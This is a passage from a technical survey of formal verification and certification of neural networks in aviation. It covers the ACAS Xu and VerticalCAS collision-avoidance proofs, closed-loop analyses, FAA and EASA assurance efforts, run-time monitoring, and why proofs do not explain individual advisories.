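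*Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance* (Irfan, Julian and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to 50 networks for ACAS sXu, the version for small unmanned aircraft, trained on a lookup table from an early prototype. With 6.9 million cells, the analysis could not rule out a near mid-air collision (within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically). With 34.6 million cells, it proved that the aircraft would be at least 1,000 feet apart horizontally when they lost vertical separation.

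The same networks were not locally robust everywhere. The team used Marabou to check a sample of regions in which the table always gives the same advisory. In the median network, 99.66 per cent of the volume tested was robust, but in the worst network only 67 per cent was. Every network gave a different advisory from the table somewhere. The closed loop can tolerate some of these errors because the network gives a new advisory every second.

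The proof assumes that the aircraft fly at constant speeds of 186 and 142 feet per second, that the intruder doesn't turn, and that turn rates are exact. Irfan and colleagues then allowed the turn rates of both aircraft to be slightly off. The table shows the horizontal separation, in feet, that they could still guarantee. "Any start" includes intruders that begin far above or below, while "same altitude" covers only those that approach at the aircraft's height.

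| Turn-rate error (degrees per second) | Networks, any start | Lookup table, any start | Networks, same altitude | Lookup table, same altitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 781 | 2,601 | 2,756 |
| 0.1 | 819 | 410 | 2,545 | 1,789 |
| 0.2 | 475 | 280 | 2,438 | 1,778 |
| 0.5 | | | 820 | 460 |

A figure below 500 feet means only that the analysis could not rule out a collision, not that one can happen. Even so, the proof covering every possible start to an encounter failed with an error of 0.2 degrees per second, which is small for a real aircraft. The guarantees were usually better for the networks than for the table they imitate.

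In *Neural Network Verification Methods for Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Properties*, Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues defined ten encounters for the original ACAS Xu networks, such as a head-on approach, an intruder closing from the left and a faster intruder coming from behind. Two tools, NNV and nnenum, found all ten safe.

Each encounter fixes the speeds and headings and varies only the starting position of the aircraft carrying the system. With NNV, the position varies by 100 feet in each direction, and in the chase from behind it varies along only one axis. With nnenum, it varies by 5,000 feet along one axis and 200 feet along the other. The system operates at distances of up to 60,760 feet and over a wide range of speeds, so the ten encounters cover a tiny part of what can happen. They also use only the five networks for aircraft at the same altitude.

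### Collisions in the original networks

*Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) points out that there was no proof that the ACAS Xu networks prevent collisions from every starting state. Bak and Tran tried to find one, and made the task as easy as possible by assuming perfect sensors, an intruder that flies straight at constant speed, and an aircraft that follows each advisory exactly and immediately.

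They worked backwards from the collisions. For each group of collision states, they calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier. They kept only the states in which a network would have given the advisory that leads to the collision, then went back another second. If they reached a state in which the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, they had found a complete path from an ordinary start to a collision.

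To determine the advice, they ran the networks on states rounded to a grid. They then replayed every collision path on the original networks.

The search covered about 1.27 million groups of collision states and usually found a collision within a minute. When Bak and Tran replayed the paths without rounding, the aircraft still collided. In one case, a fast intruder approaches from behind while the other aircraft is already moving clear of its path, and the network's command turns that aircraft back into the path. Developers usually judge such a system by how much it reduces total collisions in simulation, and a system can do well on that measure while causing collisions that would not otherwise have happened.

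In another case, the advice switches from "weak left" to "strong right" a few seconds before the collision, just as the intruder's bearing passes from −180 to +180 degrees. Both bearings point directly behind the aircraft, but they lie at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran consider this jump in the input a strong candidate for the cause.

Their results are consistent with the ten proofs by Manzanas Lopez and colleagues. Both studies include a chase from behind, but the proofs apply to a small set of starting positions at fixed speeds, while the backward search covered every speed and direction the networks accept.

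Random simulation would have revealed part of the problem. Bak and Tran simulated 150 million encounters between aircraft at the same altitude and found about 17 collisions per 1.5 million. In all of these, the aircraft with the system flew at 452 feet per second or less, whereas the backward search found a collision at 882 feet per second. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, simulation found only about one collision in 21 million encounters.

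Bak and Tran obtained a proof for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. It took 32 minutes and 3.7 million cases. But it applies only to the system with rounded inputs, and it checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft approaching head-on at 1,200 feet per second each get 2,400 feet closer between checks, so they could pass through the 1,000-foot-wide collision zone unnoticed. At 964 feet per second, just below the proved range, the original networks can cause a collision.

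### The 2026 closed-loop competition

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) presents the latest results of a yearly competition for closed-loop tools. Four tools competed on 12 benchmarks. None of the networks had more than a thousand neurons, whereas VNN-COMP includes an image classifier with over 13 million. Closed-loop tools must bound the network again at every time step, and the errors in the bounds can build up. The tools solved almost the same problems as in 2025, although JuliaReach became much faster.

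Some of the systems are still hard to verify. In one benchmark, the task is to prove that a network can bring a small four-rotor aircraft to a target height and hold it there. CORA proved this in 33 seconds, CROWN-Reach (an extension of α,β-CROWN) took almost an hour, and JuliaReach could not prove it.

The collision avoidance benchmark uses VerticalCAS, which advises the pilot to climb or descend. The aircraft starts 129 to 133 feet above the intruder and is already descending. For the next ten seconds, it must not come within 100 feet of the intruder's altitude. The pilot may respond to an advisory with different accelerations, so the tools tested both a middle choice and the worst one. CORA and CROWN-Reach got the same results, each in less than half a second:

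| Initial descent (feet per second) | Middle response | Worst response |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | proved | proved |
| 22.5 | proved | violated |
| 25.5 | violated | violated |
| 28.5 | violated | violated |

The tools found violations in five of the eight tests, but no network could have passed the four tests with the fastest descents. An aircraft that starts 129 feet above the intruder, descending at 25.5 feet per second, still sinks 29.5 feet in two seconds even if it immediately pulls up as hard as the benchmark allows. That brings it within 100 feet of the intruder vertically. The violations also aren't collisions, because the aircraft start 25 seconds away from losing horizontal separation and at least 15 seconds remain when the test ends. The tools' results were correct, but the property they checked was a poor test of whether the network is safe.

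### Putting the motion into the property

A well-chosen property can take the aircraft's motion into account, so that checking single decisions can help show that the whole flight is safe. Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019) did this for an earlier set of VerticalCAS networks in *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*. They call an advisory "safeable" if the aircraft can follow it for one second and then still escape with the strongest available climb or descent. If the network gives a safeable advisory whenever one exists, an aircraft that starts in a safeable position never collides.

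The property to check is therefore that the network never gives an unsafeable advisory when a safeable one exists. An aircraft that accelerates steadily follows a curve, but Reluplex accepts only straight boundaries, so the team replaced the curves with straight lines. They always enlarged the region to include every dangerous state, and they cut it into narrow slices.

Reluplex checked 42,032 queries in 11 hours and found counterexamples in 3,957 of them, or 9.4 per cent. Most involved the advisory "clear of conflict". Some of these counterexamples may be harmless because the regions were slightly too large, but the networks had no general guarantee of safety.

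Collins Aerospace and Boeing took a similar approach in 2023 with a network that had already been tested in flight, in a controlled test with two light aircraft. Boeing had trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a simulator rewards good behaviour and penalises bad, so there was no lookup table to compare it with. The network was supposed to keep the aircraft at least 2,000 metres from an intruder.

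The engineers used Marabou to check what happens at exactly 2,000 metres, where the distance between the aircraft must not shrink any further. Suppose both aircraft fly at the same speed and the intruder is on the right. The distance shrinks if the network's aircraft turns right beyond the intruder's heading, because their paths then converge. The network can turn its aircraft by at most 3 degrees in a second, so its choice can affect whether the distance shrinks only when the headings differ by less than 3 degrees. The engineers therefore considered only those headings.

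Marabou found violations at every intruder angle the engineers tried. In each case, the network could have kept the distance from shrinking but did not. The engineers suspect that the simulator rarely produced such situations, so the network had few examples to learn from. The check doesn't show whether an ordinary flight would ever reach these states, but a backward search like Bak and Tran's could help answer that.

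They also wrote down what the network should do in six typical encounters, such as turning when an intruder approaches head-on and staying on course when it is far away. The network violated these expectations in five of the six. Unlike the separation rule, the expectations come from an engineer's judgement, so a violation is a reason to investigate, not necessarily a fault.

### Rules for part of a policy

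The ten properties of the original ACAS Xu networks leave most of the policy unspecified, and some are odd requirements even where they apply. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues object that the limit of 1,500 on the "clear of conflict" score in property 1 reflects how the designers built the network. The aircraft's behaviour depends only on which score is best, so a better rule would require "clear of conflict" to have the best score.

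Engineers also have to specify which inputs can occur. They usually take the smallest and largest value of each input in the training data and allow every combination of values within those ranges. In *Practical Formal Verification of Industrial Neural Networks in Aerospace*, Liu argues that this region is too large, because aircraft inputs often depend on each other. For example, it could include sea-level air pressure at an altitude of 30,000 feet. A solver may find a counterexample among such impossible combinations, but it would be irrelevant to certification.

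Liu, an engineer at Collins Aerospace, suggests using the convex hull of the data instead. This is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the data points. Its boundaries are flat, so verification tools can handle it directly. It excludes many impossible combinations of inputs, but it may also exclude real conditions that are missing from the data. An aircraft that relies on such a proof would need a run-time monitor, or some other way to detect when its inputs leave the region.

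### When no formula defines the right answer

For a network that processes camera images, even a partial specification is hard to write. An engineer can define "within 1,800 feet" with an inequality, but no formula over pixel values defines "runway" or "vehicle". Developers therefore often test local robustness around sample images.

In *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain* (2021), Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues at Imperial College London and Boeing analysed a Boeing network that recognises people and vehicles and reports anything else as a new kind of object. They used a verifier called Venus, which translates each query into a mixed-integer program. The network has about 100,000 neurons and takes images of 255 by 255 pixels. The team tested 20 images, with a two-hour limit per query.

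| Largest change to any pixel value | Proved robust | Counterexample found | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The proofs cover very small changes. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do, an ordinary digital image stores them in steps of about 0.004. A change of 0.001 is smaller than one step, so a proof at that size covers only one image that a camera could store in this format. A change of 0.01 is large enough to include neighbouring images, but at that size Venus proved nothing and found counterexamples for half of the images tested. One counterexample made the network report a vehicle as a new kind of object.

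The proofs also do not show that the network is accurate. Kouvaros and colleagues tested only images that the network already classified correctly, and its overall error rate was about 30 per cent. In real camera images, rain, glare and unfamiliar angles change many pixels by much more than 0.01. The team calls for richer specifications, such as robustness to changes in contrast or colour saturation.

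The other network decides whether an aircraft should abandon a landing because a vehicle might be in the way. It has only eight inputs, which give the position, heading and speed of the aircraft and the vehicle. If the network estimates that the probability of a collision is above 0.75, the aircraft abandons the landing and tries again.

Venus solved each query in less than a second. The team took 50 situations that had ended safely in simulation and 50 that had ended in a collision, all of which the network had judged correctly. When they varied every input by up to 1.5, all 50 safe situations remained below the threshold and 45 of the 50 collision situations stayed above it. In the other five, Venus found a nearby input for which the aircraft would continue its landing.

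These five cases might be dangerous mistakes or correct decisions. The team found that the network was most sensitive to the vehicle's speed, and suggested that a slightly slower vehicle may no longer be in the way, which would change the right decision. Someone would have to run the simulator on each counterexample to find out which are mistakes.

Checking robustness is useful for finding inputs where a small sensor error changes the decision. But a robust network is not necessarily safe, since one that always advised "clear of conflict" would be perfectly robust and would never prevent a collision.

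### Agreement with a whole policy

ACAS Xu's lookup table is a full specification, and a "Safety Net" uses the entire table instead of a few rules. Christensen and colleagues built Safety Nets for HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS in 2026 and released the code.

They trained networks on the whole table, then ran them at every grid point and stored the correct advisory wherever a network was wrong. In flight, the system rounds the current state to the nearest grid point and uses the stored advisory for that point if there is one. Otherwise, it runs the network. The result matches the original table at every grid point, however inaccurate the network is. A more accurate network only reduces the number of corrections to store.

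| | HorizontalCAS | VerticalCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points, in total | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Points where the network is right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.2 MiB | 1.4 MiB |
| Size of the corrections | 1.5 MiB | 221.4 MiB |

Both systems would fit in the 512 MB of a recent flight management computer. A more compact file format could shrink the VerticalCAS system to about 20 MiB. On a desktop processor, each decision took less than a tenth of a millisecond, while the aircraft needs only one decision per second.

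This approach helps with a requirement from EASA, the European aviation regulator, that developers show how much worse a network could perform on new inputs than on its training data. This difference is usually very hard to estimate. In a Safety Net, the training data include every grid point, and rounding ensures that the network never receives any other input, so Christensen and colleagues argue that the difference is zero.

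An earlier version, from 2021, divided the inputs into 304,000 boxes and tried to prove that the network agreed with the table throughout each box. A fast bounding tool handled the easier boxes, and Reluplex and another solver handled the rest. Wherever the proof failed, the system used the table. This guarantee covers every input inside a box and doesn't depend on rounding, but the study fixed the speeds of both aircraft and considered only aircraft at the same altitude. The 2026 version uses no solvers because it checks only the grid points.

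The 2026 systems are also much simpler than the real ones. HorizontalCAS fixes the speed of both aircraft at 200 feet per second, while the published standard covers speeds from zero to 600 knots, or about 1,000 feet per second. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a full version of ACAS Xu would need about 1.2 billion grid points for each network, compared with 54,000 in HorizontalCAS. They make no claim about the size of the resulting Safety Net.

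A system that always agrees with the table is only as safe as the table. With a turn-rate error of 0.1 degrees per second, Irfan and colleagues could prove that their networks were safe, but could not prove the same of the table. Replacing the networks' advice with the table's wherever the two disagreed could have invalidated that proof. A Safety Net therefore still needs a closed-loop analysis, although its grid of rounded inputs suits the method that Bak and Tran used.

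## What research has the FAA sponsored, and what evidence does it ask for?

The FAA has partly funded research on neural network solvers and sponsored studies of how a developer could argue that a trained system is safe. It does not require developers to use a solver or any other particular tool. For now, the agency and each applicant work out together what evidence a project needs.

### Who paid for what

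The FAA helped fund some of the early solver research. Katz and colleagues credited grants from the FAA and Intel in a short paper on robustness, published the same year as the Reluplex paper. Reluplex itself was not an FAA project, but the agency was developing ACAS Xu at the time and had an interest in the work. The Reluplex team thanked an FAA official, Neal Suchy, for comments and support, but the only grant they credited came from Intel. These acknowledgements don't show that the FAA commissioned the early research or chose the method.

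GE's work has a clearer link to the FAA, which sponsored its researchers to study the assurance of machine learning in several phases. *Assurance of Machine Learning-Based Aerospace Systems* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2023) reports on the first phase, which GE carried out under an FAA contract. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) reports on the third. Both reports carry a notice that the findings are the authors' own and are not FAA policy.

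Both GE reports are mainly about the argument that connects evidence about a network, which could include a solver's proof, to the safety of the aircraft.

### The Overarching Properties

DO-178C relies on tracing code back to requirements, which doesn't work for learned weights. The FAA and NASA are therefore considering another basis for approval, called the Overarching Properties. A developer has to show that a product has all three:

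- **Intent:** the defined behaviour, usually a set of requirements, correctly and completely captures what people want the product to do.
- **Correctness:** the product does what the requirements define, under foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity:** any part of the product that the requirements don't call for has no unacceptable impact.

One rule for the ACAS Xu networks is that they must never advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and closing. Intent concerns whether this rule and the others together capture what pilots and regulators want. Reluplex's proof that the networks obey the rule is evidence of correctness. Innocuity concerns everything else the networks might do, including their advice in the many situations that no rule covers.

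Innocuity is especially hard to show for a neural network, because nobody can identify the weights that serve no requirement. The FAA's July 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* describes innocuity as the largest challenge for AI.

GE's researchers start by listing the ways the network could contribute to a hazard, including by giving an ordinary wrong answer. For each, they write a requirement, either for the network's own component or for the equipment that receives its output. If the list is complete and the requirements deal with everything on it, no part of the network can cause unacceptable harm. But Paul and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to prove that the list includes every possible failure condition when a system operates in the real world.

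GE applies the Overarching Properties only to the component that contains the network. Developers can still use DO-178C and the other existing standards for the rest of the system.

### A backup battery

For their first case, GE's researchers chose a flight recorder's backup battery, a system whose failure would have only minor consequences. The battery keeps the recorder running for several more minutes when the aircraft loses its main power supply. One small network estimates how much the battery has aged, and another estimates how much charge it has left. These estimates could reduce unnecessary charging and discharging, so the battery would need maintenance less often.

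One requirement is that the system call for maintenance when the battery's health falls below 70 per cent, with a tolerance of 1 per cent either way. This is precise, but a solver could not prove it from the network alone, because no exact formula gives a battery's true health from measurements such as voltage, current and temperature. A solver could still check related properties, such as whether a small error in the temperature reading can change the estimate by more than 1 per cent.

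Showing that the estimates are right requires data. The team used NASA's laboratory measurements of four lithium-ion batteries. They developed the ageing network on three of them and kept the fourth for testing, but trained the charge network on only one. This was enough to illustrate the argument, though four batteries are little evidence of how the networks would perform across a whole fleet.

### A runway alignment system

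The 2026 study examines a much more dangerous function. GE's researchers used a real neural network in a hypothetical system that steers an aircraft by camera along the centre of the runway after touchdown. They assumed design assurance level A, the strictest, to test their argument thoroughly.

The aircraft has three cameras, one on the nose and one on each wing, which feed separate units. In each unit, an input filter rejects images unlike those used in training. The network then estimates how far the aircraft is from the centre line and at what angle it is pointing. The flight management system uses the estimates from all three units to decide on a correction, then sends commands to the autopilot.

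GE took the network from earlier research. Its creators wanted to analyse it with Marabou, so they made the images much simpler:

1. They cropped out the sky and the aircraft's nose.
2. They resized the image to 128 by 256 pixels and converted it to greyscale.
3. They divided it into 128 squares of 16 by 16 pixels and averaged the 16 brightest pixels in each, which left an image of 8 by 16.
4. They shifted the brightness so that the average value was 0.5.

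The network therefore has only 128 inputs. It has 32 hidden nodes and about 2,300 weights and biases, about a sixth as many weights and biases as an ACAS Xu network. The GE report gives no result from Marabou or any other verifier.

A proof about this network would apply to the 128 numbers it receives, not to the camera's original image. Two very different scenes can produce the same 128 numbers, and the network would give the same output for both. GE's argument assumes that the developer verifies the image processing separately and uses exactly the same processing in training, qualification and flight.

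All the images came from a flight simulator, with one type of aircraft on one runway. The table compares the network's error on test images with that of networks trained only on the condition being tested. The error combines the squared errors in distance and angle, so it doesn't convert into metres.

| Test condition | Trained on all conditions | Trained on this condition only |
|---|---|---|
| Morning | 3.2 | 2.3 |
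| Afternoon | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Overcast | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| Night | 15.7 | 21.6 |

GE's researchers chose the network trained on all conditions. Its error at night is still four to six times as large as in the other conditions. Networks trained without night images did far worse, with errors between 69 and 103.

A proof of local robustness would not reveal this problem, because an estimate can be stable and still be wrong by a wide margin.

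### Do the safeguards work?

GE's argument allows for the network being wrong. A network can give a wrong answer for a normal image that was not in its training data, and nothing inside the unit can detect the error. The design therefore relies on the input filters, the redundant units, and an alarm in the flight management system. The alarm announces a failure when the estimates from all three units disagree for ten consecutive cycles.

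Each safeguard has gaps. The filter rejects images that differ from the training data. Because the training data include night images, a filter that works as intended would let night images through, even though the network performs worst on them.

Three units help most if they fail independently. If all three contain the same network, darkness or glare could cause the same error in each, and their matching outputs would not set off the alarm. Using different networks or kinds of sensor would reduce this risk. The cameras' different positions help somewhat, but all the training images came from a simulated camera on the right wing, so the data do not show how well the network would work with the other two cameras.

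The alarm is also delayed. If each cycle lasted one second, the same as the interval between the training images, the alarm would come about ten seconds after the disagreement began, which is a long time for an aircraft moving fast along a runway. A real system would probably run faster, but its designers would have to show that the delay is short enough.

The alarm doesn't steer the aircraft, so if it makes the system discard the estimates, the aircraft loses steering unless a pilot or another system can take over. One version of GE's concept has no human who could. GE's hazard assessment classifies both loss of steering and incorrect steering as catastrophic.

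Paul and colleagues present redundancy only as a simple example and say that several other methods are possible. They mainly contribute a list of what a developer must show, and leave open how to show it. The correctness argument can use local properties such as robustness, so a solver's proof could serve as evidence for it. Other parts of the argument need different evidence, for example that the training data represent the conditions in which the aircraft will operate.

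### What the FAA has asked for since 2024

In its roadmap, the FAA distinguishes learned AI, which stops changing before it enters service, from learning AI, which continues to change while it operates. The ACAS Xu networks are learned AI. A developer can assess a learned system before approval, and must assess each new version before installing it. A learning system changes in flight, so the developer cannot assess each version beforehand and would have to assess the learning process itself. The FAA gives learning AI a lower priority and treats it as a subject for research.

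This distinction matters for solvers because each retrained version of a network needs new proofs. For networks as small as ACAS Xu's, a solver is now fast enough to check every update.

The FAA expects its existing regulations to be adequate for learned AI. They require equipment to perform its intended function and any failures to be mitigated to an acceptable level, but there is no accepted way to show that a trained network meets these requirements. The roadmap mentions several possible approaches, including criteria for choosing suitable formal methods, extensive stress testing, and the Overarching Properties. It lists formal and numerical methods as a research topic, with an assessment of numerical methods due in the second quarter of 2026.

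The FAA wants to begin with functions whose failure would have minor effects, then apply what it learns to more critical ones. For each project, it and the applicant use issue papers to work out suitable criteria. The final criteria go into special conditions, which can guide later projects. The roadmap estimated that internationally harmonised methods for highly critical learned systems might be possible in three to five years, between 2027 and 2029.

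The FAA also planned more general documents. It scheduled drafts of a policy statement and a policy memo for the end of 2024 and position papers on particular uses of AI for early 2026, but gave no date for formal advisory circulars. It is unclear how many of these have appeared. The FAA's page *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed no drafts on 28 September 2026, but the agency publishes final documents elsewhere. It is also unclear whether the FAA has approved a neural network for a highly critical airborne function.

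A system that relies on issue papers is flexible but gives new applicants little guidance. A bill in the 119th U.S. Congress would require the FAA to publish a plan for improving the issue paper process and, where practicable, creating stable policy. The bill concerns aircraft certification in general, not only AI.

Members of Congress raised questions in 2026 about SMART, the FAA's own AI tool for air traffic. Manufacturers do not install SMART on aircraft, so its use would not show that the FAA accepts neural networks in airborne systems. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2026), which includes the FAA, has a policy for its internal uses of AI, but that policy does not set the evidence that an aircraft manufacturer must provide.

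### Run-time assurance

A developer can limit the harm a network can do instead of proving that it always behaves safely. In run-time assurance, a simple monitor checks the system during operation. If the aircraft approaches a dangerous state, the monitor switches control from the network to a simpler backup that engineers can verify by conventional means.

In the drone example, the wind pushes the drone half a metre towards a wall every second. Suppose that a network can move the drone by up to one metre per second in either direction, and that nothing else is known about the network. The backup always moves the drone one metre per second away from the wall. Once a second, the monitor measures the drone's distance from the wall and gives control to the backup if that distance is 1.5 metres or less.

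- **Network in control:** the drone starts the second more than 1.5 metres from the wall. The network and the wind together can bring it at most 1.5 metres closer, so it cannot reach the wall.
- **Backup in control:** the backup moves the drone one metre away and the wind pushes it back half a metre, so it ends the second half a metre further from the wall.

The drone therefore never hits the wall, whatever the network does. The proof doesn't involve the network's weights, so it would also work for a network too large for any solver.

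The disadvantage is that the monitor may intervene unnecessarily. The network in the earlier example would safely hold the drone half a metre from the wall, but this monitor would never let it get that close. If a solver proves that the network never moves the drone towards the wall, then only the wind can bring the drone closer while the network is in control, and the monitor needs to intervene only at half a metre or less.

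The FAA lists three questions about such systems. Did the developer design the monitor's model correctly? If the backup is safe, why not use it all the time? How confident can anyone be that the backup is safe? The drone example suggests an answer to the second. Its backup avoids the wall but would keep flying the drone away from it, so the backup is useless for work near the wall. Answering the other two requires evidence about the monitor, the backup and the switch between them.

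A monitor also needs reliable information. The drone's monitor needs the distance to the wall, and a monitor for GE's runway system would need the aircraft's position. If the camera networks are the only source of this information, the monitor can check whether their outputs agree but not whether they are correct. Run-time assurance is therefore easier for collision avoidance, where engineers can define a dangerous state using distances and speeds, than for recognising objects in an image.

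*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) examines run-time assurance alongside other methods of verification and risk reduction. It recommends new AI-specific standards and certification processes, and further research on real-time monitoring and on how people work with AI. The report appeared in June 2026, but the project ended in September 2024, so its assessment of verification methods may not reflect the latest solvers.

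### Europe and the joint standard

The European regulator, EASA, worked with Collins Aerospace on ForMuLA, a project that published its report in 2023. It studied how formal methods could support the approval of machine learning, using a network that estimates how long a mechanical part will last. The properties studied included robustness to small changes in the input and the requirement that the estimate not rise when signs of wear increase. The leading tools in VNN-COMP later handled networks of this kind easily.

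In November 2025, EASA also proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07.

Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, three engineers from the helicopter and avionics industry, compare the FAA's approach with Europe's in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. The FAA starts with individual applications and learns from them through issue papers, while Europe starts with standards. The FAA's approach lets a company begin before general rules exist, but the company cannot be sure in advance what evidence will be enough. The European approach offers more certainty, but a standard written before there is much experience may require the wrong things.

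Both sides are involved in the joint industry standard, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. The draft that SAE International and EUROCAE presented to the FAA in August 2025 has a narrow scope:

| | Draft of the first issue |
|---|---|
| Training method | supervised learning, in which the network learns from examples with known answers |
| Changes in service | none; the network must not continue to learn |
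| Highest airborne assurance level | C |
| Left out | information security and human factors |

Both of GE's battery networks would fit this scope, but the runway system would not, because GE assumed level A. The Boeing collision avoidance network that Collins Aerospace checked with Marabou would also fall outside it, because Boeing trained it with reinforcement learning. The committee plans to cover that method in a second issue.

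The committee describes its approach to safety as performance-based, with set thresholds and accepted levels of error. Under this approach, a proof that a network never breaks a rule would be useful evidence, and so would a good estimate of its error rate. The error rate may be more useful for functions where some error is unavoidable, such as estimating a battery's charge.

The first SAE ballot on the draft produced about 1,800 comments, and the committee planned a second for March 2026. In a 2026 conference talk, *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation*, Kirov still described the standard as under development. It is unclear whether the committee met its June 2026 target for publication. After the standard is published, the FAA will have to decide whether to accept it as a means of compliance, and developers of systems above level C will still need another way to show compliance.

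## Why does a proof not tell a pilot why the system decided as it did?

A pilot who asks "why this advisory now?" wants to know which facts about one encounter led to it. A proof about a neural network doesn't identify those facts, because it shows only that the output stays within limits for every input in a region that includes the encounter. Accident investigators need the reasons most, while pilots in the middle of a conflict may be better off without them, since they have only seconds to act.

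### Two networks that pass the same proof

Suppose that a collision avoidance system receives two numbers, the distance d to the intruder in kilometres and the closing speed c in kilometres per minute. It advises a turn if its network's output is above zero. Engineers require a turn whenever d is at most 2 and c is at least 6. Here are two possible networks, each with a single ReLU:

- Network A computes max(0, 5 − d).
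- Network B computes max(0, c − 4).

Both satisfy the rule. Within the region, A's output is never below 3 and B's is never below 2, so a solver that searches for a violation answers UNSAT for both. But A uses only the distance and B uses only the closing speed:

| Distance | Closing speed | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 8 | turn | turn |
| 1.5 | 1 | turn | no turn |
| 8 | 8 | no turn | turn |

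At a distance of 1.5 and a closing speed of 8, both networks advise a turn, A because the intruder is near and B because it is closing fast. The same theorem holds for both networks, even though a pilot who asked for the reason should get a different answer from each.

A solver could distinguish the networks by checking a different rule. The rule "turn whenever the intruder is within 2 kilometres, at any closing speed" holds for A but not for B. Safety requirements seldom include such rules, because they usually state what a system must do and not which inputs it should rely on.

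The ACAS Xu proofs also don't explain individual decisions. One rule that Reluplex proved forbids "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. All four turn advisories satisfy that rule, so if a network advises "strong left", the proof does not explain why it chose left over right.

### Counterexamples and certificates

A counterexample shows that a failure exists, but not what caused it. Suppose engineers ask whether network B turns whenever the intruder is within 2 kilometres. The solver might return d = 0.3 and c = 2.7, for which B's output is zero. This disproves the rule, but it doesn't show that distance has no effect on B, or that the output is zero for every closing speed up to 4. An engineer might wrongly suspect a problem at very short distances.

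Bak and Tran faced this difficulty with one of the collisions they found in the original ACAS Xu networks. They suspect it was caused by the jump in the bearing input when the intruder passes directly behind the aircraft. To confirm this, someone would have to remove the jump, for example by retraining the network on the sine and cosine of the bearing, and check whether the collision still happened.

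A failed robustness check comes closer to giving a reason than a proof does, because it yields two nearby inputs with different advice. This resembles a counterfactual explanation, which *Semantics and explanation* (2020) describes as identifying input changes that would have led to another outcome. But according to the paper's subtitle, counterfactual explanations can produce adversarial examples in deep networks. These are small input changes that flip the decision but would make no sense to a person as a reason.

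The certificate for an UNSAT answer helps even less. One of the ACAS Xu proofs took 548,496 splits, which would take more than six days to read at one split per second. Each split records only whether some internal sum is positive or negative, and engineers have no names for most of those sums. Nearly all of the proof concerns encounters other than the one the pilot is in.

An investigator could follow only the branches that contain the actual encounter, leaving at most a few dozen splits. But this would only describe part of the network's calculation. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) observe in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* that anyone can "explain" a network's output by going through all its computations, but the result may not help a human reader understand the output.

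### What counts as an explanation?

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question. Miller surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science to find out what people expect from such an answer.

The main finding is that people ask why one thing happened instead of another that they had expected, even if they don't mention the alternative. For example, "Because she was hot" explains why Elizabeth opened the door instead of leaving it closed, but not why she opened it instead of turning on the air conditioning, since being hot is a reason to do either.

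Pilots could have several contrasts in mind when they ask about an advisory. The philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber, whom Miller cites, distinguish contrasts between properties, between objects and between times. For collision avoidance, the corresponding questions would be:

- Why a strong left turn and not a weak one?
- Why must we turn when the other aircraft can fly straight on?
- Why "strong left" now, when the advice a second ago was "weak left"?

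The advisory is the same each time, but the answers could differ. A contrast also makes the explainer's work easier because, as *Explainable AI* (2017) notes, the answer has to cover only the difference between the two cases, not every cause of the event.

People also expect an explanation to select one or two causes from a possibly endless number, to suit what they already know. They find probabilities less useful than causes. A pilot who asks why the system advised a turn learns little from hearing that its advice is right in 99.99 per cent of encounters.

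Miller recommends a formal definition of cause by Halpern and Pearl, which shows exactly what a proof leaves out. Informally, a set of facts caused an event if it meets three conditions:

1. The facts and the event all occurred.
2. With some other values for those facts, the event would not have occurred.
3. The set contains no irrelevant facts.

In the encounter where the distance is 1.5 and the closing speed is 8, the distance caused network A to advise a turn, because A would not have advised one at a distance of 7. The closing speed was not a cause, since no other closing speed would have changed A's advice. For network B, the closing speed was the cause and the distance was not. Applying this test requires finding inputs that change the advice, but the proof covers only a region where the advice never changes.

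According to Miller, most researchers no longer accept Hempel and Oppenheim's theory as an account of everyday explanation. Under that theory, to explain an event is to deduce it from general laws and particular facts. A proof would then count as an explanation, because if the network is proved to advise a turn everywhere in a region, and this encounter was in that region, it follows that the network advised a turn. A standard objection is that anyone can deduce a flagpole's height from its shadow and the angle of the sun, but the shadow is not the reason the pole is that tall.

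Miller also distinguishes explanation from justification. A justification shows that a decision was good, but does not necessarily show how it was reached. By this definition, a proof that the advisory obeyed a rule is a justification, but only a partial one, because the rules may be incomplete.

### Who is asking?

Cima and colleagues wrote their report for a joint project between EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops autonomous flight software. They distinguish explanations of a whole system from explanations of a single output. They expect regulators, designers and accident investigators to use both kinds, and pilots and other operators to use only explanations of single outputs. How simple an explanation must be depends on how much time and expertise the person has.

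The table applies this approach to a collision avoidance network and adds air traffic controllers.

| Person | Typical question | Time to understand the answer | What a proved property offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Why turn, when I can see nothing ahead? | seconds | grounds for trusting the advisory, but not the reason for it |
| Controller | What will the aircraft do next? | seconds | limits on what the system can advise |
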